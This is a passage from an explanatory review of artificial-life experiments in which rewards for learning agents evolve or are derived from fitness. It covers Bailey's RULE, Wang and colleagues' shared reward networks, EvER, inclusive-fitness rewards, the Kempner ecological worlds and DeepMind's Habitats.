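| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. Learning only delayed the collapse, because the Ents kept learning to collect coins. In the populations that survived with RULE, the coin weight fell to about 0.03, and the Ents left many coins on the ground.

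The way RULE achieved this differs from selection in ERL. All Ents share one policy network, which learns from everyone's rewards, so an Ent's own weights barely affect its behaviour and selection can't favour it for having good ones. But Ents that happen to collect fewer coins have more time to eat and mate, so they have more children and pass on lower coin weights.

Suppose a fraction p of births are to mothers who collected fewer coins than expected, the other births are to mothers who collected more, and each adjustment has size β. The average coin weight then changes in each generation by

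β × (1 − 2p)

If β is 0.01 and p is 0.6, the weight falls by 0.002 per generation, so it takes 130 generations to fall from 0.3 to 0.04. A growing supply of coins works against this at first, because many mothers collect more than expected and raise the weight. RULE can therefore be too slow. Nine of 12 populations survived when Bailey made the coins mildly poisonous and increased them slowly, but none of 12 survived when the poison was stronger and the increase was quick. Bailey attributes the failures to the speed of the increase, but the poison was also stronger.

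RULE also responded to objects that the Ents had never met. The coin weight started close to zero, and Ents continued to ignore coins that were useless. When coins provided energy and helped the Ents reproduce, the weight rose to its maximum of 1.

These results are the clearest evidence that populations can benefit from changing what they learn to pursue, since nothing else Bailey tried saved them. Random mutation and selection might also have reduced a harmful coin weight in agents that each learn from their own reward, as Kanagawa and Doya's do. Bailey didn't test such a population, so the results don't show that mothers need to adjust the rewards. Bailey also chose the starting weights and the list of things an Ent could find rewarding, so RULE had much less to discover than evolution did in AL.

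### Rewards selected for the success of a group

Bailey's Ents have separate rewards and a shared policy. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead gave the players in a game separate policies and a shared reward network. They studied situations in which selfish behaviour harms everyone in the long run, using explicit fitness measured in game points.

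In the game Cleanup, five players collect apples from a field. Apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick them too quickly destroy the supply of apples. Each player learns from its own points plus the output of a small evolved network, whose inputs are the recent points of all five players. These inputs fade by 2.5 percent per step, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps.

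Some simple numbers show what such a network can add. Suppose a round of cleaning produces ten apples, which the five players share equally, and costs the cleaner three apples it could have picked in that time. The group gains seven apples but the cleaner loses one, so a player that learns only from its own points won't clean. If it also receives a reward of k for each of the eight apples that other players get, cleaning is worth

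2 − 3 + 8k

This is positive when k is above one eighth. But the cleaner still gets one fewer apple, so selection on individual scores favours players with a lower k.

Wang and colleagues found this conflict in their experiments. Players without a reward network scored close to zero in Cleanup. Other players each had their own reward network, evolved on that player's score, and were matched with partners at random. They did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

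Two changes solved the problem. The first matched cooperative players with each other, which worked only if they also had reward networks. The second gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total score, while still selecting policies by individual scores. The second method worked with random partners and did about as well as a reward earlier researchers designed by hand.

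The shared network succeeds because all players in a game use the same one, so none can exploit the others by having a more selfish reward. When the network encourages cleaning, the benefits go to players that carry it. Wang and colleagues compare such a network to a cultural norm that can spread independently of the individuals who follow it. The result shows how to evolve cooperative rewards, but it is weaker evidence that natural selection would produce them, because animals don't usually share a replaceable reward system with everyone they meet.

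Whether a reward diverges from fitness depends on how fitness is defined. A reward for other players' apples diverges from fitness if that means a player's own score, but can match it closely if it means the group's total. The 1990s experiments on ERL and auto-teaching didn't separate individual from group fitness, although Ackley's hand-edited creatures suggest the difference could matter in AL too.

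### Deriving a reward from fitness

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward that evolution has slowly aligned with fitness can become misaligned again when other agents are evolving too, because changes in their behaviour affect which actions help an agent survive and reproduce. Evolving rewards also takes a lot of computation, because evaluating each one requires an agent to learn from it over a lifetime.

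Abrantes and colleagues' alternative, Evolution via Evolutionary Reward (EvER), gives agents a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. Relatives then act like a team, cooperating more the more genes they share. No animal could have this reward, because it requires knowing which other individuals are alive and what genes they carry. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that it is possible only in a simulation.

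*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes several rewards of this kind. In one, an agent's reward at each step is

R(t) = sum of s(i, j) over all agents j alive at time t

where s(i, j) is the fraction of positions at which the genomes of agents i and j match. Another version rewards births and penalizes deaths, again weighted by similarity, which makes it equal to R(t) − R(t−1).

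The second version has the same form as the learning signal in ERL, so it also telescopes. Suppose the number of living agents with a certain genome goes from 1 to 3 to 5, then back to 3 and 1, and no other agent shares any of its genes. The first reward adds up to 13, while the changes that make up the second add up to 0, as they would if the number had stayed at 1. A learner that added up the second reward over this period without discounting would gain nothing from the temporary growth of its family. The two rewards can therefore favour different behaviour, even though both seem to measure reproductive success.

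In two simple worlds, Abrantes and colleagues found that EvER produced agents that survived and reproduced their genes better than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. This shows that learning from a reward close to fitness can work well. But they did not compare EvER with agents that learned from an evolved reward, so the result does not show which kind of reward is better. They say only that their reward is always aligned with fitness, not that it is optimal, and the work on optimal rewards supports this caution.

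### Evolution without a reward, and rewards without survival

A project at Harvard's Kempner Institute removed the learning signal. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) describe worlds with up to a million cells and more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network. Children inherit a mutated copy of their parent's network, which then stays the same for life, as the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*.

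The agents need water, energy and biomass, a material they must collect to reproduce. In one world, agents that wandered from the sea onto a beach often failed to find their way back and died there, and biomass from their bodies built up on land. In a typical population without a sense of direction, this drained the sea of biomass, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a comparable population with a built-in compass, some agents began travelling inland around step 150,000 to collect the biomass, and the population lasted the full two million steps. With the compass, this behaviour evolved in every run on grids of at least 256 by 256 cells, while populations in smaller worlds were more likely to go extinct.

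In the 2026 trials, most populations that evolved without learning died out long before the step at which the Kempner agents began their trips inland. The largest Kempner runs began with 32,768 agents, and those that started in the sea had plenty of food, so selection could act for far longer and on far more variation. The poor results of evolution without learning in AL may therefore reflect small populations and harsh starting conditions. But Bejjani and colleagues did not include a population that learned, so their results don't show whether evolved rewards would have produced the same behaviour sooner or prevented some of the extinctions.

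*Habitats* evolves rewards without making survival depend on them. In this Google DeepMind system, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) use language models to write and modify short programs that serve as reward functions. The system trains a new policy on each reward, then scores every policy on every reward. A reward stays in the population only if the policy trained on it outscores all the other policies and random behaviour on that reward.

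This rule favours rewards that agents can learn from and that lead to distinct behaviour. For example, if a policy that learned to leap scores higher on the crawling reward than the policy that learned to crawl, the system discards the crawling reward. In one run, a versatile policy displaced several specialists this way before the language models wrote new rewards that restored variety.

The resulting behaviour can be useful for tasks that played no part in the selection. Bolouri and colleagues took 15 evolved policies for a card game and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new tasks. After 10,000 rounds of training, the controller won 62 percent of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 rounds. These training figures don't include the computing time spent evolving the 15 policies.

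Agents in ERL also need rewards they can learn from, but only because agents that learn badly tend to die. *Habitats* selects rewards only for being learnable and distinct. One of its rewards taught a simulated cheetah to gallop backwards, and such a reward can persist as long as no other policy is better at galloping backwards.
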